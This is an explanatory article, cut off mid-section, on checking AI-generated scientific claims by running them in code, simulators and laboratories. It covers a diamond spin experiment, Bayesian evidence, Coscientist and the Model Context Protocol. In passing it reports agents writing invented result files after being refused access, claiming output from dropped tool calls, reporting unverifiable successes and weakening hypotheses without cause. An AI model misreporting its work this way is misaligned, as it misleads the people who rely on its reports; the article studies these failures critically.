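# Testing AI-generated scientific claims by running them: code, simulators and laboratory experiments

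## How running a claim can count for or against it

AI systems built on large language models can now carry out most stages of a research project. They can propose a hypothesis, write the code or laboratory protocol to test it, start the run, analyse the results and draft a paper. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes an earlier system, a robot called Adam, which in the 2000s formed competing hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and carried out experiments to distinguish between them, and revised their probabilities. Systems based on language models can do a much wider range of research than Adam, but they can also write a persuasive account of a result that nobody has obtained. Researchers therefore try to tie these systems' claims to code, simulations or experiments that can be run.

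A *claim* is a statement about the world, or about how well a method works, that a system puts forward as a result. An *executable environment* is a program evaluator, a dataset with analysis code, a simulator or a laboratory that accepts a specified run and returns an outcome the system did not write. It matters most that the system did not write the outcome, because a language model can reword an argument until a reader accepts it but cannot change a photon count by rewording. King adds that the physical world, unlike a business rival or an enemy in war, does not try to deceive experimenters. The system still chooses which run to make and how to interpret the outcome, and much of the trouble starts with those choices.

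### One claim from hypothesis to verdict

Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, had a group of AI agents work on a diamond containing nitrogen-vacancy centres, defects in which a nitrogen atom sits beside a missing carbon atom. Microwave pulses can turn each centre's quantum spin, and a laser can read it out through the brightness of the fluorescence. The pulses do not act on all spins alike, so the measured signal averages over an unknown spread of errors. An agent acting as principal investigator chose to ask how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the average response, over that spread, to every sequence of up to L pulses that differ only in phase (their offset within the microwave cycle).

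The agent hypothesized that predicting the response to any sequence of L pulses requires L² + 1 calibrations, or ten for three pulses, whatever the distribution of errors, provided that each spin keeps the same error throughout a sequence. It proved this by showing that all possible responses lie in a space of L² + 1 dimensions, so the response to any sequence is a fixed weighted sum of L² + 1 suitably chosen ones. With fewer calibrations, two different ensembles of spins can give the same results in every calibration and still respond differently to an untried sequence. But the proof only covers spins in a model, so the agents had to run an experiment to test whether the spins in an actual diamond are similar enough to those in the model for the predictions to be correct.

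The *operationalisation* of a claim is its translation into a particular run with a predicted outcome. The agents' first attempt at this could not have distinguished their law from plain curve-fitting. They planned to measure a complete grid of nine three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones, and from these to predict four further three-pulse sequences, the targets. The principal investigator agent then noticed that ordinary Fourier interpolation over the nine grid points would yield the same four values, so a correct prediction would have supported both explanations equally. It rejected the design and replaced it with one that used five three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones, for which the law and interpolation gave different predictions. For the contrast S = (−T₁ + T₂ + T₃ − T₄)/4, where the T's are the four target signals, two interpolation rules gave exactly zero whatever the calibrations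 turned out to be, while the law gave a number that depended on the calibrations.

An *evaluator* is the code, or the instrument together with its analysis, that turns a run into a score or verdict. The principal investigator fixed this evaluator's rules before the run. Ten accuracy criteria required the measured contrast to be within 20 per cent of the predicted one, and the result for each target to differ from its own prediction by less than 30 per cent of that contrast. Separate controls checked the apparatus. Two of them checked whether shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount left the response unchanged, as it should even if the law is false. The possible verdicts were support, contradiction and inconclusive, and any run that failed a control had to count as inconclusive, even if it met every accuracy criterion.

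The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed both phase controls. An experimentalist agent, which operated the instrument, traced the failure to drift. The signal had risen by 7.6 per cent over the morning, then jumped another 2.9 per cent at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. Because the run alternated between two control programs every ten minutes, measurements that should have matched were taken at different times, and the signal had drifted between them. A *valid run* is one that carries out the intended test, whatever its result. This run did not, and the principal investigator recorded the verdict as inconclusive.

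The next step was a *repair*, a change to code or protocol that makes a run valid without changing the claim. In a pilot, shortening the alternation to 30 seconds did not fix the failing phase controls, but switching phases inside a single program did. The acceptance criteria stayed the same. The new run collected 21,600 one-second records over six hours and passed every control. The measured contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot. The law had predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and both interpolation rules had predicted zero.

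The run is strong evidence for a fairly narrow claim, since it covered only four targets of three pulses each in one diamond. It tests whether ten calibrations are enough, but only the proof supports the claim that fewer can never be enough. The raw photon counts also stayed on the instrument computer, so the agent that issued the verdict relied on reports from the agent that ran the experiment.

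### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows what was wrong with the rejected design. In its odds form the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false)

The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. With the nine-point grid, the law and the interpolation rule would both have passed. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and a pass would have left the odds almost unchanged.

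Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, and that true claims pass the test with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 16, so a pass raises the odds to 16 to 9 and the probability to 0.64. If false claims instead pass with probability 0.4, the ratio is 2, and a pass raises the odds to 2 to 9 and the probability to only 0.18, though a paper reporting the pass could look the same in both cases.

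Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, gets the 0.64 by counting. Of 1,000 tests, 100 concern a real effect, and 80 of these pass. The other 900 produce 45 passes by chance. So 80 of the 125 passes (0.64) are correct and 45 (36 per cent) are wrong, although the test's nominal error rate is 5 per cent.

An *evaluator flaw*, a fault that lets a run score well without having the property claimed for it, could push the false-pass rate as high as 0.4. For example, if the answers to a test set have leaked into a model's training data, the model can score well without the skill the test is supposed to measure. A *negative control*, a comparison run in which the claimed cause is absent, can expose some of these faults, because an effect that still appears cannot be specific to that cause. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For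 Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that trained scientists learn to check what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong, even when they welcome the result, and that current reasoning models do not do this reliably. This check concerns the denominator of the likelihood ratio. An agent in the diamond study did carry it out, and ruled out the first design as a result.

The prior also matters a good deal. Colquhoun assumed that 10 per cent of candidate drugs work. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* argues that if a scientist's hypotheses are right 55 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent of passes under the same test will be false. A system that generates hundreds of hypotheses is presumably right well under 55 per cent of the time unless something filters them. In the diamond study, the principal investigator rejected 75 proposals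 in about 30 hours, some because they were logically invalid or already known, others because they lacked significance or a feasible test.

Reducing an outcome to pass or fail also discards information. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and the usual threshold of 0.05 groups together results of very different strength. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates that a result at exactly p = 0.05 has a likelihood ratio of only about 3 to 1 in favour of a real effect. At p = 0.001, in a well-powered experiment, the ratio is almost 100 to 1, but if the prior probability of a real effect is 0.10, there is still an 8 per cent risk that the finding is false.

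### What a failure is worth

When a claim fails a test, the likelihood ratio is the probability that a true claim fails divided by the probability that a false one does. True claims fail with probability 0.2 and false ones with probability 0.95, so the ratio is 0.21 and a failure lowers the claim's probability from 0.10 to 0.023. Now suppose that bugs in the experimental code cut the pass rate of true claims from 0.8 to 0.4. True claims then fail with probability 0.6, the ratio rises to 0.63, and a failure lowers the claim's probability from 0.10 only to 0.066. If false claims still pass with probability 0.05, the bugs also make a pass less informative, so that it raises the claim's probability to 0.47 instead of 0.64.

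The bugs matter because a claim yields a prediction only when combined with *auxiliary assumptions*, which are the other things that must hold for the prediction to follow, such as bug-free code or a calibrated instrument. If the predicted outcome does not occur, then the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone cannot determine which. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem.

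In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem discusses F. E. Neumann's proposition that the vibration in a ray of polarised light is parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced from it that certain interference bands should appear, tested for them and found none. This counted against Neumann's proposition, but Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep the proposition by dropping that assumption and measuring intensity by potential energy instead. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a living body as a whole, rather than a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and examine them one at a time.

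No general rule determines what to blame when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two well-known cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and the search for an eighth led to Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

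Software makes it somewhat easier to test assumptions separately, because one can run a piece of code on a case with a known answer. Mansouri and colleagues' computational agent built a simulated copy of the experiment and tested the verdict rule on 20,000 simulated runs per case, including a case in which one target's phase was wrong by 60 degrees. Other assumptions are harder to isolate. The calibration law assumes that each spin's error stays the same throughout a sequence, and if a valid run had contradicted the law, a failure of that assumption would have been an obvious possible cause. The agents did estimate how large a departure from this assumption the law could tolerate. In a numerical test with six-pulse sequences, hidden rotations of up to about 1.2 degrees between pulses left the prediction error at the level of photon noise.

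### Judging the apparatus by the result

Anyone who blames the apparatus for a failed prediction needs some reason to think it was working badly. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the reason is often the disputed result itself. He called this the experimenters' regress. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress*, sums it up as a circle in which the correct outcome is the one a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

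Collins's main case was the search for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with early instruments, but other groups looked and found nothing. Either there was nothing to find or the other groups had done the experiment badly. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) explains that experimental work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down. The only reliable sign of a competent experiment is therefore that it gives the right result, and here scientists disagreed about what the right result was. In his view, the negative findings discredited Weber's claims only after certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments had been competent.

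Allan Franklin thinks the physicists had better grounds than that, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them again in the data, which Weber's method of analysis could not do. They exchanged data and programs, and they still saw no waves when they applied Weber's preferred method to their own data. Weber also admitted that a programming error had produced spurious coincidences between his two detectors. Collins, defending *Changing Order* (1985), replies that calibration need not have ended the argument, since Weber could have denied that an artificial pulse acts on a detector as a gravitational wave would. Collins also denies having said that the critics behaved irrationally.

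These positions are closer than they sound. A determined opponent can dispute any calibration, but some are harder to dispute than others. Rejecting the phase controls in the diamond study would mean rejecting standard physics that the calibration law itself builds on. The correct outcome of the controls did not depend on whether the law was true, so the agents could judge the apparatus without relying on the result they were testing. The controls ruled out a run that had agreed with the law on all ten counts. An agent that judged the apparatus by the result would have taken that agreement as a sign that the apparatus was working.

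### Repair and claim revision

An *execution-time revision* is any change a system makes in response to a run's output. It is either a repair or a *claim revision*, which is a change to the hypothesis after a valid run. Rewriting the acquisition protocol in the diamond study was a repair. The agents would have made a claim revision if the valid run had shown a contrast near zero and they had then restricted their law to a narrower class of pulses. In a *closed loop*, where the results of one round decide the next round's experiments, a system may make both kinds of change many times, and if it makes the wrong kind in one round, the error carries into later rounds.

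Repairing a test only when its result is unwelcome is a way of cheating, though often an innocent one. Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for systematic errors in their measurement of the electron's gyromagnetic ratio once they had the value 1, which agreed with their theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repetitions by others eventually settled on a value that disagreed with it. An AI agent can make ten attempts in a morning. If a false claim has a 0.05 chance of passing each run, its chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. Although a true claim will almost always have passed by then, a pass raises a prior probability of 0.10 only to about 0.22. Successive reruns are seldom independent, so the exact figures will vary.

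Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, raise the same concern about data analysis. Agents produce plausible analyses quickly and can revise them endlessly, while nobody runs or publishes the experiments that would have refuted a claim. They want agents to focus on searching for ways a claim can fail. The diamond study had some protection against this problem. Its criteria stayed fixed, the drifting run kept its inconclusive verdict, and a failed control prompted the repair in a run whose result favoured the law. When an integer overflow later spoiled one diagnostic, the experimentalist agent corrected the calculation and applied the old cutoff to the same data.

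An AI agent can also weaken a claim without good reason. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents started with reasonable hypotheses and then got weak results from small synthetic experiments. They needed to redesign an underpowered experiment or build a stronger test. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the central problems, but the agents mostly responded by fixing minor points, adding qualifications or retreating to less ambitious hypotheses. The experimental results didn't justify retreating, even though it looks like scientific modesty.

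Recording a system's beliefs before and after each run would make it easier to tell good revisions from bad ones. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent without such a record went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to further hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it. The paper's protocol requires the agent to give each hypothesis a probability at the start and again at the end. The starting probabilities of the hypotheses the agent ended up supporting largely overlapped with those of the hypotheses it ended up refuting, while the final probabilities separated cleanly. This result is only partly reassuring, because the paper doesn't establish whether hypotheses with high starting probabilities survived because they deserved them or because the agent never tested them hard enough.

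### Kinds of environment compared

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorts the signals that can verify a research claim into eight ranked tiers. The ranking depends on whether a pass entails that the claim is true and whether an agent could get a pass without establishing the claim. The table compares the main kinds of environment with a language model's opinion of its own output, and gives each one's tier in brackets.

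| Check | Cost per test | What a pass establishes | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker (I) | Very low once a formal proof exists | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement expresses the informal claim |
| Program evaluator (II) | Usually low; some programs need long runs | The program did what the test required on the inputs tried | Other inputs, faults in the scoring code |
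| Dataset with analysis code (II) | Low once someone has collected the data | The predicted pattern holds in data held back from the fitting | Biased collection, rival explanations that fit equally well |
| Simulator (III) | Seconds of computing up to supercomputer time | The prediction holds under the simulator's equations | Whatever the equations leave out |
| Laboratory (III) | Hours to months, plus materials and instrument time | This sample gave this reading | Properties that no instrument measures, untested conditions, the mechanism |
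| A model's opinion of its own output (VIII) | Very low | The model rates the text highly | Errors that the model shares with the text |

The tiers in between hold citations to sources (IV), learned reward models (V), human experts (VI) and agreement among several agents (VII). Ding and colleagues rank checks by how automatic they are and how hard they are for the agent to influence, so a unit test outranks a laboratory experiment and a learned reward model outranks a human expert. The ranking does not measure how relevant a check is to the claim. For example, no unit test could have shown that the spins in a diamond follow the calibration law.

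A single project can also use several tiers at once, so Ding and colleagues assign a tier to each sub-claim. An equation that fits held-out data reaches tier II for its predictions, but the fit does not support the further claim that the equation is the true physical law rather than one of many formulas that fit. Similarly, a laboratory assay can confirm that a reaction took place without testing the agent's explanation of why, and readers easily take the measurement as evidence for the explanation.

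The time and money each test takes limit how many claims a system can test. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate takes almost no time or money in mathematics and program search, so methods there can generate and score huge numbers of candidates. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and gives only partial information. The diamond study used both fast and slow tests: 20,000 simulated runs for each case of the verdict rule, and six hours of measurement for one laboratory result. When tests are fast and cheap, a search over very many candidates can also turn up ones that score well only because of a flaw in the evaluator.

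A language model's opinion also takes little effort to get, but it ranks lowest as evidence because its errors are not independent of the claim. According to the work that Ding and colleagues review, strong models used as judges agree with human preferences roughly 80 per cent of the time, but they favour longer answers and answers in certain positions. They also favour their own answers, because a judge gives higher scores to text that is predictable to it, and its own text is. The mistake that led a model to make a false claim also makes it likely to approve that claim, so by Bayes' rule its approval is weak evidence that the claim is true.

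Adding more models helps only to the extent that they differ. A jury or a debate among copies of one model shares that model's weaknesses, and calibrating the scores shows how uncertain they are but adds no information about the world. The principal investigator in the diamond study was also a language model, but it applied a rule fixed in advance to numbers from an instrument. Ding and colleagues cite an audit called EviBound to show what can happen without this kind of check. An agent that worked from prompts alone reported success on all eight of its tasks, but none of those successes could be verified in the audit.

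## Choosing tools and repairing failed runs: Coscientist

The agents in the diamond study had to repair an experiment that had run to the end and returned numbers. Many runs fail sooner, because an agent picks the wrong instrument or calls the right one incorrectly. *Tool routing* means deciding which tool, program or instrument receives the next step of a task, and with what inputs. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) described Coscientist, an early system that makes this decision repeatedly during a chemistry experiment. They built it on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

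### The planner and its commands

Coscientist's main component, the Planner, is a copy of GPT-4 whose instructions define four commands. GOOGLE passes a question to a second language model, which searches the web and returns an answer. DOCUMENTATION retrieves and summarises pages from instrument manuals. PYTHON runs code in an isolated container, and EXPERIMENT sends code to laboratory hardware or produces a procedure for a person to follow. Each command's output enters the Planner's conversation as a new message before the Planner chooses the next command. Each choice can therefore depend on every earlier result, but the Planner receives information about the laboratory bench only through the tools.

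A toy task shows how Coscientist switches between tools. Three wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue solutions, and Coscientist had to work out which was where. The full transcript is in an earlier preprint by Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*. The Planner first wrote a robot protocol that moved 10 microlitres of each solution to a fresh well, diluted it with 290 microlitres of water and requested an absorbance measurement. The measurement came back as the name of a data file, so the Planner switched to PYTHON, loaded the file and found the wavelength that each sample absorbed most: 530, 430 and 630 nanometres. A solution looks red if it absorbs green light, yellow if it absorbs violet and blue if it absorbs red, so the Planner could identify all three. It had some help, because the message announcing the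 data included advice to think about how different colours absorb light.

Calling a tool does not always improve the answer. When Boiko and colleagues asked several systems how to synthesise seven compounds, only GPT-4 with web search reached an acceptable score for ibuprofen, but it did worse than some models without web access for ethyl acetate and benzoic acid.

### From a request to a measured product

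In the main chemistry demonstration, Coscientist was asked to carry out two palladium-catalysed reactions. The Suzuki reaction was to join phenylboronic acid to an aryl halide (a ring compound carrying a halogen such as bromine), and the Sonogashira reaction was to join phenylacetylene to an aryl halide. Coscientist had a liquid-handling robot, the Opentrons OT-2, and a plate of stock solutions that included several aryl halides, two catalysts and two bases. A second plate sat on a heater–shaker module released after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have learned the module's commands in training.

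Coscientist searched the web for the reactions' conditions and reagent proportions. It selected reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote a Python protocol for the robot. Its choice of aryl halide varied from run to run, but it never made the mistake of selecting phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction. The protocol used the wrong name for one of the heater–shaker's methods. Coscientist then searched the OT-2 documentation and corrected the protocol, which ran successfully. People carried the plates between instruments but made none of the decisions.

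The researchers analysed the mixtures by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates the compounds in a sample and measures the masses of their molecules and fragments. The Suzuki mixture gave a signal at 9.53 minutes whose mass spectrum matched that of biphenyl, the expected product. The Sonogashira mixture gave a signal at 12.92 minutes with the right molecular mass and a fragment pattern very close to that of a reference sample.

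This is good evidence that both products formed, but it doesn't show how much of each formed or whether Coscientist's reasons for choosing its reagents were correct. Chemists have used both reactions for decades, so it was almost certain beforehand that suitable reagents would couple. The demonstration mainly tested whether Coscientist could turn a request into a working protocol.

### Why the correction was a repair

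Replacing the method name was a repair, because it made the run possible without changing the claim about the chemistry. A wrong method name causes an error whether or not the reagents would have reacted, so the error has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change confidence in the claim. Revising the claim would have required a valid run. For example, if the corrected protocol had run properly and produced no biphenyl, Coscientist might have concluded that its chosen aryl halide does not couple under those conditions.

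Some errors do bear on whether the claim is true. Suppose an agent claims that a numerical method is stable, but its simulations crash whenever the time step is large. If the agent discards the crashed runs as technical failures, it loses the evidence against its claim.

A run can also fail without producing an error message. In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues describe a calculation in which the Planner tried to import SymPy, a mathematics package that its container lacked. The error message named the package, and the Planner rewrote the code in basic Python. The new code ran but had no instruction to print the result, so the Planner had to infer the fault from the empty output. In another test, Coscientist wrote valid code for a caffeine measurement at Emerald Cloud Lab, a laboratory that customers operate remotely. The code ran, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample.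 Boiko and colleagues noticed the bubble in the results and concluded that such laboratories need automated quality control.

### The general loop

The pseudocode below gives a general form of this loop. It also applies when the tool is a physics simulator.

```
write down the claim, the predicted outcome and the controls
while budget remains:
    choose a tool and inputs from the goal, history and tool descriptions
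    if the inputs fail a check of type, range or instrument state:
        correct the inputs and begin the loop again
    run the tool
    save the call and its output in the history

    if the output is an error:
        if the fault is temporary and a repeat is safe:  retry
        else if the error shows what to change:          repair the call
        else if another tool can do the same job:        switch tool
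        else:                                            stop and report the obstacle
    else if the test needs further steps:                continue
    else if a control failed:                            repair, or stop as inconclusive
    else if the outcome matches the prediction:          stop and report support
    else:                                                report the failure, then stop

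or revise the claim and retest
```

Each branch needs different information, and an agent that lacks it can end up with a misleading result.

| Branch | What the agent needs to know | What a wrong choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault is temporary and the first attempt had no lasting effect | Add a reagent twice, or repeat a valid test until it passes |
| Repair | Which input, line of code or instrument setting caused the fault | Change the experiment as well, so that it tests a different claim |
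| Switch tool | The new tool measures the same quantity | Produce a difference that comes from the instruments |
| Revise the claim | The run was valid | Give up a true claim because of a bug |
| Stop | The agent cannot fix the fault, or the test is complete | End a test that a simple repair would have saved |

Retrying needs the most care. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that a timeout does not prove that an operation failed. A pump may have dispensed its liquid but lost the connection before confirming, and a retry would then double the dose. The agent should check the state of the sample or instrument before repeating such a call.

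Repeating a valid test because its result was unwelcome gives a false claim another chance to pass. The decision to retry should therefore depend on whether the run was valid, not on whether its result favoured the claim. Some agents repeat themselves without learning anything. *SciAgentGym (2026)* describes an engineering problem in which a model kept calling the same shear-stress routine without updating the torque, until it reached its call limit.

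### How often agents choose wrongly

Most of the recent measurements come from models with public weights and at most 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They are more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for predicting how often a leading model would fail.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, built chains of calls in which each tool returned a number, and the next tool depended on whether that number was odd or even. They measured the share of correct calls when the model received a correct history at every step (p), and again when it had to work from its own history, mistakes included (g). The loss caused by earlier mistakes is then

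L = 1 − g / p

For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, p was 0.572 and g was 0.179 on six-step chains, so L was about 0.69. L was almost the same for another small model. All 389 errors that followed a correct history were wrong choices of tool. This is partly due to the design, since the only input was a number that the model had to copy. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, made no errors in 298 steps.

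The 69 per cent loss overstates how much an earlier mistake impaired the models' later calls. After one wrong call, a model no longer has the number that the scoring rule expects and cannot recover it, so every later call counts as wrong. Noorain and colleagues rescored each call by whether it followed correctly from the number the model actually had. By this measure, an earlier mistake lowered the two small models' accuracy by only 15 and 32 per cent, because much of the time they applied the rule correctly to a wrong number. Similarly, a laboratory agent could carry out every later step correctly on the wrong sample without any of those steps returning an error.

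Recovery also depends on how the error reaches the model. Woo and colleagues tested three kinds of error: temporary faults, where the model should repeat the call; errors that named a value to correct; and refusals of access, where the model should stop and tell the user. When the error appeared only in the tool's output, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary fault in at most 37 per cent of cases. When the software restated the error as a note in a user message, the same five almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors.

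How the software added the note to the conversation also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B normally stopped after 95 per cent of the errors it could not fix. This fell to 2 per cent when the note replaced the failed call, but rose to 100 per cent when the software kept the failed call and put the note in a new message after it. These notes also included an instruction on what to do next, so the experiment measured how models respond to guidance, not whether they can diagnose an error unaided.

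An agent that fails to stop may report a result it never obtained. In a small test with six tasks and two models, Woo and colleagues asked a coding agent to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the added notes, one model wrote a result file in 33 per cent of runs and the other in 50 per cent, and the contents must have been invented. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

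A related fault can occur even when the agent has tried to run the experiment. *APEXA (2026)*, which describes a system for processing data from a synchrotron (a large X-ray source), warns that the institution's text-only gateway can silently drop a tool call. If the model then claims to have obtained output, a check of that output could approve a result from a run that never happened. The history in the loop should therefore come from the software that executes the calls, not from the model's account.

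Scoring only the final outcome can hide many of these problems. *ParaRecover (2026)* tested how well models recover from tool errors. Every model completed more than 89 per cent of its tasks, but all scored poorly on efficiency because of redundant calls and execution errors. In a laboratory, redundant calls would use up samples and instrument time.

### Free code or predefined functions

Coscientist wrote free code, which could be any Python program that used the robot's commands. The alternative is to give the model predefined functions whose inputs have fixed names and types, such as a flow rate that must be a number. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for several instruments. To read a laboratory balance with free code, a program has to take a line of text from the instrument, extract the number and check for a question mark, which means the reading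 has not settled. The predefined version is `balance.read`. If the model's free code omits the question mark check, an unsettled reading produces a wrong mass and no error message.

Predefined functions also let software check a call before the equipment carries it out. But a call's arguments can have the right types and still make no physical sense. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills (2026)* gives the examples of a microscope stage tilted by 95 degrees, a negative exposure time and a region of interest outside the image. Fixed limits can catch the first two, but catching the third requires the dimensions of the current image. Checks can also cover a whole experimental design, as in the protein-synthesis laboratory described later.

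*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy (2026)* describes a system that combines such a check with extra feedback. Its agents prepared the tip of a microscope that images surfaces at atomic scale. Software checked each call against a list of permitted capabilities before passing it to the instrument, then returned the result along with related measurements the human operator had chosen in advance. These measurements gave the agent some evidence of what its action had done to the tip. After human-guided training, agents produced usable tips in two runs without further help.

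The main advantage of free code is that it can do things nobody anticipated. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, favour code as the link between a model and its environment because a computer can execute it, the surrounding software can inspect it, and it can preserve the state of a task between steps. In the diamond study, the repair that worked was to switch phases inside a single control program, which a fixed set of measurement functions might not have allowed. A bug in a predefined function also affects every experiment that uses it, so the function's correctness becomes an auxiliary assumption.

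Structured calls can also introduce errors. When Boiko and colleagues asked models to choose reaction conditions in a fixed data format, GPT-3.5 yielded very few data points, mainly because it could not keep to the format. *Beyond the Leaderboard (2026)*, a review, cites a 2024 study of tasks that need several calls, in which models in dedicated function-calling modes made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that received ordinary text prompts. Current models are far better at producing valid calls, but they can still choose the wrong action in a valid format.

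A laboratory can use both interfaces. Free-form code suits data analysis, where a mistake wastes a few seconds of computing and the agent can run the program again. The narrower interface is usually better for pumps and heaters, though less flexible, because a bad command can ruin a sample or damage the equipment.

### Finding a tool in a large library

An agent with four commands can keep all their descriptions in its prompt, but this is harder with hundreds of functions. *EAA (2026)*, a paper on an agent system for characterising materials, also notes that models commonly get worse at calling tools when they have too many options. Many systems therefore retrieve a few relevant descriptions first and let the model choose among those.

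Coscientist did this with the robot's documentation. An embedding model converted each of the 14 sections into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had vectors close together. It converted the Planner's query in the same way, and the software returned the sections with the closest vectors, up to a limit of 7,800 tokens (word fragments). Unlike a keyword index, this method can find a section that uses different words from the query. Boiko and colleagues described it as critical for supplying information about the heater–shaker.

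The researchers gave GPT-4 Emerald Cloud Lab's guide to its experiment functions and asked which ones suited a request. They judged every answer correct, but they were judging relevance, which is a loose standard. For a request to find out what a complex mixture contained, GPT-4 listed 16 functions, from gel electrophoresis to X-ray diffraction. Someone still had to choose among them, and the choice depends on facts about the sample that the request didn't include. In a second stage, the system took a single function, summarised its documentation and wrote the code to call it.

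Retrieval can leave out the right tool, but a model may also choose the wrong tool when the right one is available. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) studied such errors on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. The correct tool's description received the most attention in 80 per cent of the failures, compared with 21 per cent expected by chance. Moving or duplicating that description corrected at most 23 per cent of failures, while intervening in the step that turns attention into a choice corrected 59 to 91 per cent.

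### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting language models to tools, so a laboratory can describe an instrument once and make it available to different agents. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an application sends a `tools/list` request to a server, which returns each tool's name, description and input schema. To use a tool, the application sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs. The server can also publish an output schema, which the application can use to check the form of the result.

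MCP separates protocol errors, such as malformed requests and calls to unknown tools, from tool execution errors, such as a failed service or an input outside the permitted range. Applications should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call, but passing on protocol errors is optional. If the heater–shaker's methods had been MCP tools, Coscientist's incorrect method name would have been a call to an unknown tool, and an application could have withheld the error that the Planner needed. Model Context Protocol's *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that is now part of the standard, moved invalid inputs into the execution category so that models could correct them.

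The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made its core stateless, so the protocol no longer keeps a session that links one call to the next. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) describes the revision as the largest since the protocol's launch. If a server needs to keep information between calls, such as which plate an experiment is using, it returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. The stateless design makes servers easier to run, but a model that copies the wrong identifier could send a valid command to the wrong plate. MCP standardises the form of the exchange, and the tools must check whether a command makes sense for the experiment.

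### Experiments as code in a battery laboratory

Yang and colleagues built a further layer for physical laboratories. A person or an AI agent writes a specification of the experiment, listing the instruments, operations, settings and dependencies. A compiler checks the specification and converts it into an ordered graph of operations, which other software translates into each manufacturer's commands. The design also includes a central record of the laboratory's state. Before a heater starts, for example, the software should confirm that the heater is free, that the requested temperature is safe and that the calibration is still valid.

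The specification must also define details that written protocols often leave ambiguous. "Incubate for 24 hours" could mean 24 hours from the command or 24 hours after the chamber reaches a stable temperature, which may take hours. Two laboratories could follow the same instruction, get different results and wrongly treat the difference as evidence about the hypothesis.

The researchers tried the system on Clio, an automated battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. Clio measured the ionic conductivity of lithium sulphate solutions in water at 298 kelvin, using six concentrations from 0.43 to 2.58 moles per kilogram. Conductivity was highest at 2.15 moles per kilogram, and the measurements were consistent with earlier studies. Clio's original software would also have measured density and viscosity every time, but the new specification left these steps out. Yang and colleagues report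 that this saved time and material but give no figures.

The experiment shows that the software can coordinate a pump, a valve and a measuring instrument well enough to reproduce known results. It provides little evidence of how well AI agents would use the software, because the researchers defined the experiment themselves and report no success rate for agents. They also did not introduce faults, such as an expired calibration or a drifting sensor, to test the checks.

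## Programs scored by an evaluator: AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer

Coscientist and the Clio laboratory made few enough runs for people to look at every result. When a run takes only seconds of computing, a system can make thousands unattended and use the scores to decide what to try next. In *evolutionary program search*, a language model edits a program, an evaluator scores the edited version, and the next round of edits starts from the best versions.

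### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

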